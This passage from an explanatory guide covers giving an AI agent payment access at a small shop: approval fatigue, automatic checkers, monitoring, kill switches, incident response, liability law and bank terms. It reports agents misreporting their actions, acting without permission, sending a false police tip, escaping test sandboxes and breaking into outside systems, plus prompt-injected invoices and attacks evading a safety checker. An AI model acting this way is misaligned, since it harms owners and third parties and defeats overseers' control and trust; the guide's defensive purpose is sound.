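If the owner lowers the approval threshold to $500, they spend another 50 minutes a month on approvals and check another $7,000 in payments, which seems worthwhile while the agent is new. Approving every payment takes five hours a month, as long as it took to pay the invoices by hand.

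These percentages describe genuine invoices. A fraudster who knows the threshold will ask for less, say $950, so the shop's mandate also leaves the decision to the owner when a payment of any size involves a new payee, a changed account number or an unmatched invoice. Such payments should come up only occasionally with regular suppliers.

### How well people approve

Most of the data on approval comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users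 are careless.

In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

The testers had nothing at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. An owner would probably check their own payments more carefully. The fall in attention is still a reason not to review every payment by hand. Suppose the six largest of 60 invoices make up 37.5% of the money, and the owner catches 17% of wrong payments when checking only those six but 5% when checking all 60. If errors are equally likely for every dollar, checking six invoices stops 6.4% of the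 wrongly paid money (17% of 37.5%), while checking all 60 stops 5%. Attention would probably fall less if the owner spread the 60 decisions over a month.

An automatic check can reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Anthropic's check, a separate model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to only 89.6%. But when Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past the check, it missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. At the shop, the checker first compares each invoice with its order, leaving the owner to judge what code cannot, such as whether the goods arrived broken.

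People may also examine a whole plan more critically than a single step. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual requests, although plans may contain more to disagree with. The owner could approve a short weekly list of bills, but should decide on each large one separately to avoid overlooking a bad payment.

Experienced users approve fewer of the agent's actions beforehand but interrupt it more often. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent work without asking about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for experienced users. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in 9%. This approach suits programming, where a user can often undo the last step, but a stablecoin payment may be final before the owner has read about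 it.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. The shop's approval screen should not have that button for payments.

The owner can use the study's method to measure their own attention. Once a month, the accountant adds a false invoice to the approval queue, and the checker blocks it even if the owner approves it. An owner who approves several false invoices needs fewer approval requests or a clearer screen.

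### What the approver should see

An approval request needs to show the payee, amount and account number that the payment system will use. If the agent writes the request, the owner may approve a payment that differs from the description. For example, a manipulated agent could describe a $1,450 transfer to a stranger as the usual packaging order.

An agent may also misreport what it has done when nobody has manipulated it. OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, according to a *Wall Street Journal* interview that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model also tended to go ahead without asking permission.

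The rule about when to ask for approval therefore belongs outside the model, like the spending limits. In Muruaga's design, nothing a model writes counts as authorisation, and a high-impact action cannot go ahead without a valid approval token.

At the shop, the checker should write the approval request. It takes the supplier's name and account number from its own list and the amount from the payment order. It also shows the amounts of the original purchase order and the last payment to that supplier. The agent's explanation can appear underneath, labelled as the agent's. The owner reads all this in the bank's app, on a phone the agent cannot control. The screen needs as much protection as the approval button. In the Bybit theft, staff approved transfers on a web page that attackers had altered.

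### Catching what approval misses

The owner won't see most payments before the agent sends them, and will sometimes approve a bad one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection so that when one fails, another can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alert. A small business can do the same with cheaper tools.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
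|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | One person's mistake, dishonesty or stolen login | An invoice or screen that fools both people |
| Instant alerts | Rapid payments, refused requests and activity at odd hours | One ordinary-looking payment, or anything that happens while nobody is reading alerts |
| Daily reconciliation | Duplicates, payments without an order and payments missing from the agent's report | A payment that matches a false order |
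| Independent log | Failed attempts and efforts to hide an action | Anything nobody looks for |

**Two-person approval** suits the few actions that could do the most damage, such as changing a supplier's bank details or making an unusually large payment. The second person has to check the request without relying on the first. Two inattentive people still offer little protection. If each independently caught 13.6% of bad requests, the testers' average, they would together catch only about 25%, compared with 96% if each caught 80%.

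**Alerts** should come from the bank or the checker, because a faulty agent may not report its own fault. The owner might ask for an immediate alert for any refused payment, any payment outside business hours and any third payment within an hour. Alerts for every routine payment would soon tire the owner as much as approval requests for every invoice.

**Daily reconciliation** means comparing the bank's list of payments with the shop's orders and deliveries every day, which limits how long a fault can continue unnoticed. If the owner reconciles at 08:00 each day, including weekends, the fault that began at 20:00 on Friday lasts 12 hours instead of 60. With the illustrative cap of $1,500 a day, the largest possible loss falls from $6,000 to $3,000, because the fault spans two calendar days instead of four. Without a cap, the morning check would come too late to save any of the $40,000.

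In Muruaga's system, the agent cannot act unless the surrounding software records evidence of the action in an **independent log**. The shop's checker already keeps such a log, which is also the best record of near misses. Ten refused attempts to pay an unknown account would not appear on a bank statement, but they would be good reason to stop the agent before it found a payment the checker would accept.

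### How long it takes to notice

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police the false tip mentioned earlier. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and took another nine days to tell the police. The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but not submitting forms.

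According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), the police had the submission all along but found it in the website's records only after Anthropic called. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so the harm was small. But the error would have taken just as long to discover if the tip had been more convincing, because nobody was comparing what the agent had sent with what it was supposed to do.

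Other cases took even longer to come to light. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes an attack on an outside organisation's computer in January 2026 that Anthropic disclosed only in September, describing it as newly discovered.

OpenAI's experience shows how much monitoring can help. Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July after escaping from a cybersecurity test. Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI* explains that the company had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors in that test. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Detecting a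 known incident in a replay is easier than detecting a new one, but the monitors were soon tested on a new incident too.

In September, a model in training found a way to reach the internet. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes confusion over whether to stop it. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

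OpenAI already had a rule for such cases. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that staff had 30 minutes to establish that an alert was false and, if they couldn't, had to pause the run immediately. The September case suggests that a written rule isn't enough if the people on duty are unsure whether it applies.

### What a 35-second stop can do

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping its research models. Each job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing any output. If someone has ordered the job to stop, the software refuses the job's request for output. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a stop order takes effect within 35 seconds, and the system doesn't rely on the job to obey.

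The delay exists because the software stores recent permissions briefly instead of asking about every request. If Control Room itself breaks down, the software refuses all requests (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). The shop's checker should fail the same way. The owner should also ask the bank how long a token keeps working after someone revokes it, since payment systems may store permissions too.

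The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a person or monitoring program must first notice the problem and decide to act. OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

The last few seconds matter little in the shop example. Using its illustrative figures, a fault could cost $10,000 an hour without a daily cap, so a 35-second delay would cost about $97 on average. Noticing the fault after one hour instead of 60 hours would save $30,000 of the $40,000 in the account.

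If the shop responded as quickly as OpenAI did in September, it would lose about $3,000 before a person began looking and another $24,500 while people decided whether to stop the agent. If the agent could spend only from the separate $3,000 account, the account would be empty by the time the person began looking, but the shop would lose nothing more.

### The first hour of an incident

The people in the shop need to know in advance what to do. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a response plan for AI companies in which staff agree beforehand on the warning signs, each person's role and the steps to take. The shop's version could fit on one page. It might let any employee stop the agent if nobody can match a payment with an order within ten minutes, but allow only the owner to restart it. A false alarm would only delay a few invoices until the next day.

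If someone is in danger, for instance because the agent has let in an intruder, they should get to safety and call the police first. Otherwise the order is:

1. **Revoke the agent's credentials.** Do this at the bank, the checker and the door controller, from a device the agent cannot use. End any open sessions as well, because changing a password may leave them running. Then check that a harmless request with the old credential fails.
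2. **Freeze the accounts.** Ask the bank to block outgoing payments from every account the agent could reach. If the agent had its own account, wages and rent can still go out from the main one.
3. **Halt pending payments.** Cancel anything scheduled, and ask the bank to recall transfers that have already left. For stablecoins, ask the issuer to freeze the tokens.
4. **Preserve the logs.** Save the records from the bank, the checker and the lock, along with the agent's conversation, its memory and the invoices it read. Do not delete a suspicious email or reset the agent, since a planted instruction may be the only evidence of the cause.
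5. **Notify the people affected.** Tell suppliers whose payments will be late and customers whose details may have leaked. Contact the police, the insurer and the agent's maker where relevant.

Revoking access comes first because an agent that still has it can make new payments while the owner is cancelling old ones. If two people are available, one can call the bank while the other saves the logs. A timed practice run will show whether an employee can find the right phone number and the right screen without the owner's help.

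### Why telling the agent to stop is not enough

Typing "stop" sends the agent a message, which it will often obey, but doesn't disable its credentials. A payment may already be waiting at the bank, a helper agent may be carrying out part of the task, and a thief with a copied credential won't see the message. An invoice may also have contained hidden instructions to treat a request to stop as a test.

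Some models are also more persistent than others when they meet a restriction. OpenAI says in a post that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user, while a new one built for long tasks often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way out of its isolated environment.

An agent can fail to stop when it tries to. In the January attack that SC Media describes, a test version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to exit. The software didn't let it exit, so it looked for other ways to complete the task and broke into a stranger's computer. Revoking its network access would have stopped the attack whether or not the model could end its own session.

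### Payment networks as a point of control

A bank can stop one shop's agent by refusing its payments, and regulators might one day use the same power on a much larger scale. Denton argued this in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, which does not speak for the Bank.

Denton argues that regulating how companies train models has limits, because a finished model can become much more capable when someone connects it to tools. Money is an especially powerful tool because an agent can use it to hire people or buy more computing power. Payments are also easy to measure, and most pass through a few large firms that can see and block them, as banks and card networks already do to enforce sanctions and anti-money-laundering laws. Cutting off an agent's payments could therefore serve as a kill switch even if the agent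 runs on many servers, and regulators could restore its access later.

Denton suggests five possible rules:

- registering the wallets that agents control
- managing more strictly the software connections that agents use
- restricting what those wallets can pay for, or how much
- flagging unusual payments by agents and referring them to someone
- preparing powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations

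The most serious practical objection to registration is that banks often cannot tell an agent from its user. Registration would cover agents whose owners comply, but not one that logs in with a customer's password. Denton argues that imperfect enforcement is enough if it makes misuse harder. That is reasonable for an agent that needs to spend a lot of money, but less so for small unauthorised purchases. In Denton's own example, an OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking the journalist who was using it, a payment that no card network would have found unusual.

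Agents can use cryptocurrency to avoid banks and their identity checks, and Gong expects finance between agents to be tested there first. Strict rules for bank payments might push more agents to use it. Denton replies that most real economic activity still depends on the regulated system, and that regulators can watch the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Watching the exchanges gives regulators some control over an agent that needs ordinary money to pay wages or buy equipment, but little over one that can buy everything it needs with cryptocurrency.

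Many harmful actions do not require a payment. Payment controls could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, which they did by exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, or prevented the Philadelphia tip, which needed only a web form. Both cases weigh against Denton's claim that AI systems without financial access cannot act on a meaningful scale in today's economy.

A broad cut-off would also stop agents that were working properly, and whoever controlled it would have considerable power over other people's business. Denton leaves open whether a central bank, a consumer regulator or a new authority should control it. The shop's owner would need to be able to pay suppliers by hand during a cut-off, which is another reason to keep the payee list and unpaid invoices somewhere a person can use them without the agent.

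## Settling who pays when something goes wrong

Once the owner has stopped the agent and saved the logs, someone has to bear any loss the bank cannot recover. Under US law, who bears it depends mainly on the payment method and on whether the payment counts as unauthorised.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects personal accounts against unauthorised electronic transfers, including debit card payments. Regulation E sets out the act's detailed rules, and Regulation Z has similar ones for credit cards. Regulation E does not cover the shop's current account, so a household whose agent pays its bills is a better first example.

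### When a thief steals the agent's login

Suppose the household has given its online banking password to the company that runs its agent, and a hacker steals the password from that company. Any transfers the hacker makes are unauthorised under Regulation E, which defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by someone other than the customer, without actual authority and without benefit to the customer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, describes an almost identical case in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), in which a customer shares account details with a merchant or lender and a fraudster gets them by hacking into that company's computers.

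Carelessness, even writing a PIN on the card, doesn't increase what the household owes, but reporting the theft late can. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, gives the main limits as $50 for customers who report within two days of discovering the problem and $500 for those who take longer but report within 60 days.

Suppose the household learns on Monday that a hacker has its password and has taken $200. If it tells the bank by Wednesday, it loses $50. If the hacker takes another $1,500 on Thursday and the household doesn't tell the bank until Friday, it may lose $500. If the household hasn't reported the theft within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing it, there is no limit on what it can lose from transfers made after those 60 days and before it reports the theft.

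### When the agent itself makes the payment

The law is much less clear when nobody has stolen anything. Suppose the agent misreads a plumber's $400 bill and pays $4,000. Regulation E does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it an access device, such as a card or password, and has not told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this to a relative or colleague who exceeds the authority given, and makes the customer "fully liable" until they notify the bank. A bank would argue that the same rule covers an AI agent.

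The household probably bears the loss even if it argues that the agent is not a person, unless the plumber returns the extra $3,600. The copy of the regulation published by Lexaris defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software, but an unauthorised transfer also has to come from a person other than the customer. If the agent is only a tool, a court could decide that the household made the transfer itself, just as if it had mistyped the amount. If the company behind the agent is the person, the household gave that company its password. Regulation E also requires banks to correct incorrect transfers, but this bank sent exactly what the agent requested.

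The household has a better argument if the agent does something it was never allowed to do, such as moving $2,000 to a trading site when it was only allowed to read balances. The CFPB's comment concerns someone who has authority to make transfers, which this agent lacked. The bank could answer that the regulation's exception depends only on who received the password. The Consumer Bankers Association treats it as an open question whether giving an agent access triggers the exception.

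Prompt injection is also difficult to classify. If a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing a password and uses it to transfer money, the transfer is unauthorised. If the fraudster persuades the customer to send the money, the transfer is generally authorised because the customer made it. A payment by a manipulated agent resembles the second case if a court sees the agent as the customer's tool, but the customer was never deceived and never chose to pay. Hill (2026) reported in Law360 that lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

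Telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission improves the customer's position on later payments, whatever a court decides about earlier ones. The household should therefore notify the bank as well as change the password, and keep a record of the time.

### Credit cards and business accounts

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines unauthorised use of a credit card as use that doesn't benefit the cardholder, by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A thief who steals the card number from the AI agent's maker has no such authority. The cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and the issuer has to prove that a disputed use was authorised.

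Apparent authority makes an agent's own purchases harder to dispute. It exists when something the cardholder did lets a merchant reasonably believe that whoever is using the card has permission. A cardholder who gives an agent the card number may create that impression even for a purchase nobody wanted. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the law on this point unclear "at best".

The shop gets the $50 limit too, because CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* extends the liability rules to business cards. Its bank account has much weaker protection. Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, while business transfers generally fall under state versions of Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. Under Article 4A, a business can bear the loss from a thief's transfer if it had agreed to a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed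 that procedure in good faith. The business can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief did not get in through people it trusted with payments or through a source it controlled. That may be hard to prove if an agent held its password.

Under Citi's online user agreement (2026), customers accept that the bank's security procedures are commercially reasonable, and businesses accept responsibility for unauthorised access by employees or outsiders who use the business's login.

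| What happened | Personal bank account | Credit card, including the shop's | Business bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the agent's login or card number | The bank bears most of the loss if the customer reports it promptly | The issuer bears all but $50 | The business may bear all of it |
| The agent misreads an instruction | Probably the customer | Probably the cardholder | Probably the business |
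| The agent does something nobody asked for | Disputed, but the customer is at risk until the bank has notice | Disputed, and depends on apparent authority | Probably the business |

If a thief used the agent's login to empty the example shop's separate account, the owner might lose all $3,000, but would lose no more than $50 if the thief spent the same amount with a stolen credit card number. Where suppliers accept cards at no extra charge, a business credit card with a low limit is therefore safer against theft, though it may be no better against the agent's own mistakes.

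### What US banks changed

Between October and December 2026, large US banks blocked customers' AI agents, limited them to reading data, or made customers responsible for the agents' actions. National Law Review (2026) compares the early changes, and TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* covers the November ones.

| Institution | Agents that log in as the customer | Read-only access | Responsibility for an agent's acts |
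|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | The bank blocks them | Through providers such as Plaid | From 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does |
| Charles Schwab | The firm blocks them | The firm is building its own connections | No new terms reported |
| Citi | The bank does not permit them | Through certain approved providers | Since November, the customer |
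| Wells Fargo | No general block, but the bank may restrict them | Through approved providers | Since 24 November, the bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's |
| Bank of America | The bank restricts them | Through approved providers | The customer, while the bank works on new rules with agent developers |
| PNC | No block reported | Not reported | The customer, under terms similar to Citi's |

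Blocking an agent or giving it read-only access prevents bad payments, while new terms only affect who pays for them. Schwab's planned connections would let agents retrieve balances and do research. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, the permissions Schwab sets would keep access read-only, since the connection standard it plans to use does not do so by itself.

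In its agreement, Citi cautions customers against using outside agents and holds those who use them anyway responsible for errors and for actions beyond the authority they gave. If an agent's maker leaks a customer's password, Citi says it will treat whatever anyone does with that password as authorised. It accepts no duty to investigate whether an agent had permission.

According to National Law Review, Wells Fargo's new terms make AI agents' transactions the customer's own and put the risk of using agents on the customer. Wells Fargo describes the change more mildly in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), telling customers only that it "may" treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer.

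Holding customers responsible for transactions they delegate is an older idea than AI agents. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* already applied it to people whom customers had appointed to use an account, even when the customers "did not want or intend" the transactions, unless the law prohibited this.

### Why the terms cannot remove legal rights

A bank's contract cannot take away a right that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives a consumer (U.S. Code, *Waiver of rights*, 2024). The contract can give consumers more protection than the Act does, and consumers can waive their rights when settling a dispute.

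Citi's clause on leaked passwords therefore seems unenforceable where it would make a consumer pay for a hacker's unauthorised transfers. Its clause on agents that exceed their authority applies "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", but the sentence on leaked passwords has no such exception. The bank also cannot use the agreement to avoid its duty to investigate. Regulation E requires a prompt and reasonable investigation once a consumer reports an error, and the CFPB has said that banks may not wait for more information from the customer before starting.

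The ban on waivers protects only existing rights, so if Regulation E already makes a household liable for an agent it gave a password to, the new terms take nothing away. They may also help the bank, because a customer who read them will find it harder to deny giving the agent authority. The act doesn't protect the shop's business account from such terms either.

A consumer whose bank cites the agreement should still report the payment as an error. It is safest to do so within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the payment, and sooner if someone stole the login, because the $50 and $500 limits on the consumer's liability depend on how quickly they report the theft.

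Merchants have started to write similar terms. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Target, the US retailer, now treats purchases made through AI agents as authorised by the customer, so a customer who wants a refund for a mistaken order may have to rely on the ordinary returns policy.

### Security or cheap deposits?

Banks have serious security reasons for keeping agents out. An agent that logs in with a password the customer has shared is hard to tell apart from the customer, and it weakens login checks that depend on something only the customer should have. Criminals already use fake agents to steal credentials. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account and worries that customers won't be able to trace money an agent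 has moved.

The banks would also lose money if agents looked for better interest rates. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, so $10,000 earns $10 a year, compared with $330 at 3.3%. Apollo, an investment firm, estimates that paying 3% on the deposits that now earn nothing at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings.

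Both motives are probably real, and blocking transfers serves both. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. But Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports that customers had lost money through the agent activity that prompted the October coverage. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' spare money. If a bank lets its own agent make transfers but refuses outside agents that meet the same security standards, the security argument will be less convincing.

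David Sacks, a technology investor and prominent supporter of the AI industry, wants banks to support agents that act on a customer's instructions. In a post quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he points to American Express, whose customers can connect their accounts to Meta's Muse assistant and limit or withdraw its access. He also says that giving an agent full control through a shared password carries a different kind of risk and needs care. Sacks and the banks disagree less than the public argument suggests, since both accept read-only access for now. They disagree more about how soon outside agents should be able to make payments.

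AI companies are also moving towards more limited access. Google and Anthropic have introduced read-only finance tools. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would tell a company when an agent is acting for a customer. This could help a bank recognise the agent, but it would not establish who pays for the agent's mistakes.

Consumer groups are worried about that remaining gap. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade association for banks, invited several of them, including the National Consumer Law Center, to the 2025 meeting that led to its white paper. The paper does not attribute remarks to individual participants, but it records doubts that many consumers could afford to sue an agent's maker over a small loss, especially when contracts require arbitration and bar group claims. It also warns that an agent might choose a cheaper way to pay that has fewer protections, or favour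 a merchant that pays the agent's maker a commission.

### The unfinished open-banking rule

A federal rule could make password sharing less common. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule requiring banks to provide this data free of charge, through dedicated connections, to consumers and the companies they authorise.

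Bank trade groups sued the same day. A federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement, and the 1 April 2026 compliance date for the largest banks passed without effect. The CFPB began reconsidering the rule in August 2025 and sent a revised proposal for White House review a year later, but according to National Law Review it has not published a final rule. The main questions are whether banks may charge for access, who counts as a consumer's authorised representative, and how to protect privacy and security.

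If an agent's maker counted as a customer's authorised representative under Section 1033, it could get the customer's data without the password. This would not settle who pays for a bad transfer, because, as the Consumer Bankers Association points out, Section 1033 does not deal with liability. The shop's owner also can't rely on a consumer data right to connect an agent to a business account.

### Rules in Europe and Singapore

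In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive (2015) treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. Banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if a thief used a stolen card or login, or all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

The directive also created a licence, which the United States lacks, for firms that start payments from customers' bank accounts. An agent's maker could obtain this licence or work with a firm that has one, and a bank would need a good reason to refuse the licensed firm access. If an unauthorised payment passes through such a firm, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the firm if it was responsible. This spares the customer from having to work out which company failed. EU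 negotiators reached a provisional agreement on new payment rules in November 2025, but the existing rules remain in force until the new ones apply.

The United Kingdom has similar rules in its Payment Services Regulations 2017, with a £35 limit instead of €50. They give very small firms much the same protection as consumers, so a British shop with fewer than ten staff and low turnover would probably be better protected than a similar American one. Since October 2024, British payment firms must also reimburse many customers whom scammers trick into sending a transfer, up to £85,000. It is unclear whether those rules help when the scam deceived an agent rather than its principal.

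Singapore relies partly on guidelines from its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore. These generally spare individuals and sole traders the first S$1,000 of a loss caused by an outsider, if they have met their duties. One of those duties is not to give access codes to third parties, so a customer who shared a password with an agent could lose this protection. A separate framework, in force since December 2024, makes banks and telecoms companies pay for certain phishing losses when they have failed in their duties, but it was not designed for an agent's mistakes.

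Sharing a password may be riskier in one respect for customers outside the United States. A European bank could argue that the customer was grossly negligent by sharing it, whereas under Regulation E a customer's negligence does not increase their liability for a thief's transfers.

### Refunds, insurance and escrow

Contracts can fill some of the gaps in the law. The major card networks promise that cardholders will owe nothing for unauthorised purchases, and they let issuers take money back from merchants in some other disputes. These protections mostly help after a theft or when goods don't arrive. If an issuer also advertises cover for agents' mistakes, the owner should check whether the cover includes business cards and whether the agent has to be registered.

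The owner may recover very little from the agent's maker, because software contracts commonly limit damages to the fees a customer has recently paid. If the shop paid, say, $50 a month and the contract capped damages at a year's fees, the owner could recover at most $600 of a possible $3,000 loss. A small customer can rarely negotiate a higher cap but can choose a maker with better terms. A product-liability claim over a wrong payment is also unpromising, because American courts often reject such claims when the only harm is financial.

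Insurance also has gaps. A crime policy may cover theft by employees or fraud by outsiders, but a payment made because an AI agent misread an invoice is neither. The insurer may also argue that the business sent the money voluntarily. Liability policies cover harm to other people, but in January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The owner needs to check for these exclusions at each renewal.

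Insurance may not be worth buying for small payments. With a $2,500 deductible, the shop's policy would pay at most $500 if all the money in the separate $3,000 account were lost. Insuring the $80,000 of goods in the stockroom is far more valuable.

The Agentic Risk Standard, proposed in April 2026, would make compensation part of the transaction. For ordinary work, an escrow account holds the agent's fee until the work is done properly. When the agent needs the customer's money in advance, an underwriter assesses the risk, may require collateral from the agent's provider, and promises to compensate the customer for specified failures. The customer could then be paid for those failures even though the agent has no assets.

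Cover could cost too much for routine invoices. If an underwriter charged 2%, covering the shop's $15,000 of small invoices would cost $300 a month, while the expected loss calculated earlier was $180 a year. Cover might make more sense for an unusual $6,000 purchase from an unfamiliar seller. Both sides would still need a way to decide whether the agent had failed, which is easy when a delivery never arrives and much harder when the goods are a poor choice. The arrangement is still a proposal, so the owner can't assume that an underwriter will be available.

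### When the loss is behind a door

The payment rules don't help if the agent gives a thief the stockroom code. The thief is liable for the goods but may never be found or may be unable to pay. The owner then has to rely on insurance or on a contract with the company that supplied the lock or the agent.

Some burglary policies cover theft only if there are visible signs of forced entry, and a thief who enters with a valid code leaves none. The owner should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers theft by someone who enters with a code that an AI agent issued by mistake.

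Other people can also claim against the owner, for example if an employee's laptop disappears or an intruder injures someone. Whether the owner has to pay usually depends on whether they took reasonable care, so records of the tests, the door limits and the response to earlier alarms could be important evidence. Blaming the software is unlikely to work. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That case concerned wrong information about fares, but the argument would be just as weak for software that controls a door.

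The shop owner's position is worse when the property belongs to a customer. Suppose the shop is holding a customer's $600 bicycle for collection, and the agent lets the wrong person take it. Under American common law, someone who holds another person's property and delivers it to the wrong person is often liable even if they took care. The shop would probably owe the customer $600, whatever the agent's maker had promised.

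A European household may have a further claim if defective software causes the harm. New EU rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. They cover injury, damage to private property and destroyed data, but not a mistaken payment or damage to property used only for business. It is unclear whether they cover goods stolen undamaged.

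The shop's $50,000 stablecoin reserve has little protection either. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is an open question whether Regulation E applies to cryptocurrency payments, and the shop wouldn't be covered anyway because it is not a consumer. If the agent loses part of the reserve, the owner will probably bear the loss unless an insurer or another company has agreed in advance to cover it.

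### What to settle in writing

Before giving the agent any access, the owner should put these questions to the other parties and keep their written answers.

**The bank or card issuer**

- Does it allow this agent to make payments, and through which connection?
- Who bears the loss if a thief steals the agent's credential, if the agent makes a mistake, or if it exceeds its instructions?
- Which consumer protections apply to this account, and how quickly must the owner report a problem?
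- How does the owner tell the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments, and how soon does that take effect?

**The company that supplies the agent**

- Which failures will it pay for, up to what amount, and does it have insurance or other money to support the promise?
- Where does it store credentials, and how soon must it report a leak?
- Will it provide its logs in a dispute, and how long does it keep them?
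- Must the owner use arbitration, and who pays for it?

**The insurer**

- Does the policy cover a payment that an AI agent made by mistake or after someone manipulated it?
- Does it cover theft by a person whom the agent let in, with no forced entry?
- What are the deductible, the limit and the exclusions for AI, and which safeguards must the owner keep running?

**Employees, customers and anyone else whose property is within the agent's reach**

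- Who will compensate them if the agent loses their property or lets in an intruder, and whom should they call?
- Have they agreed to the arrangement, and can they keep their property out of it?
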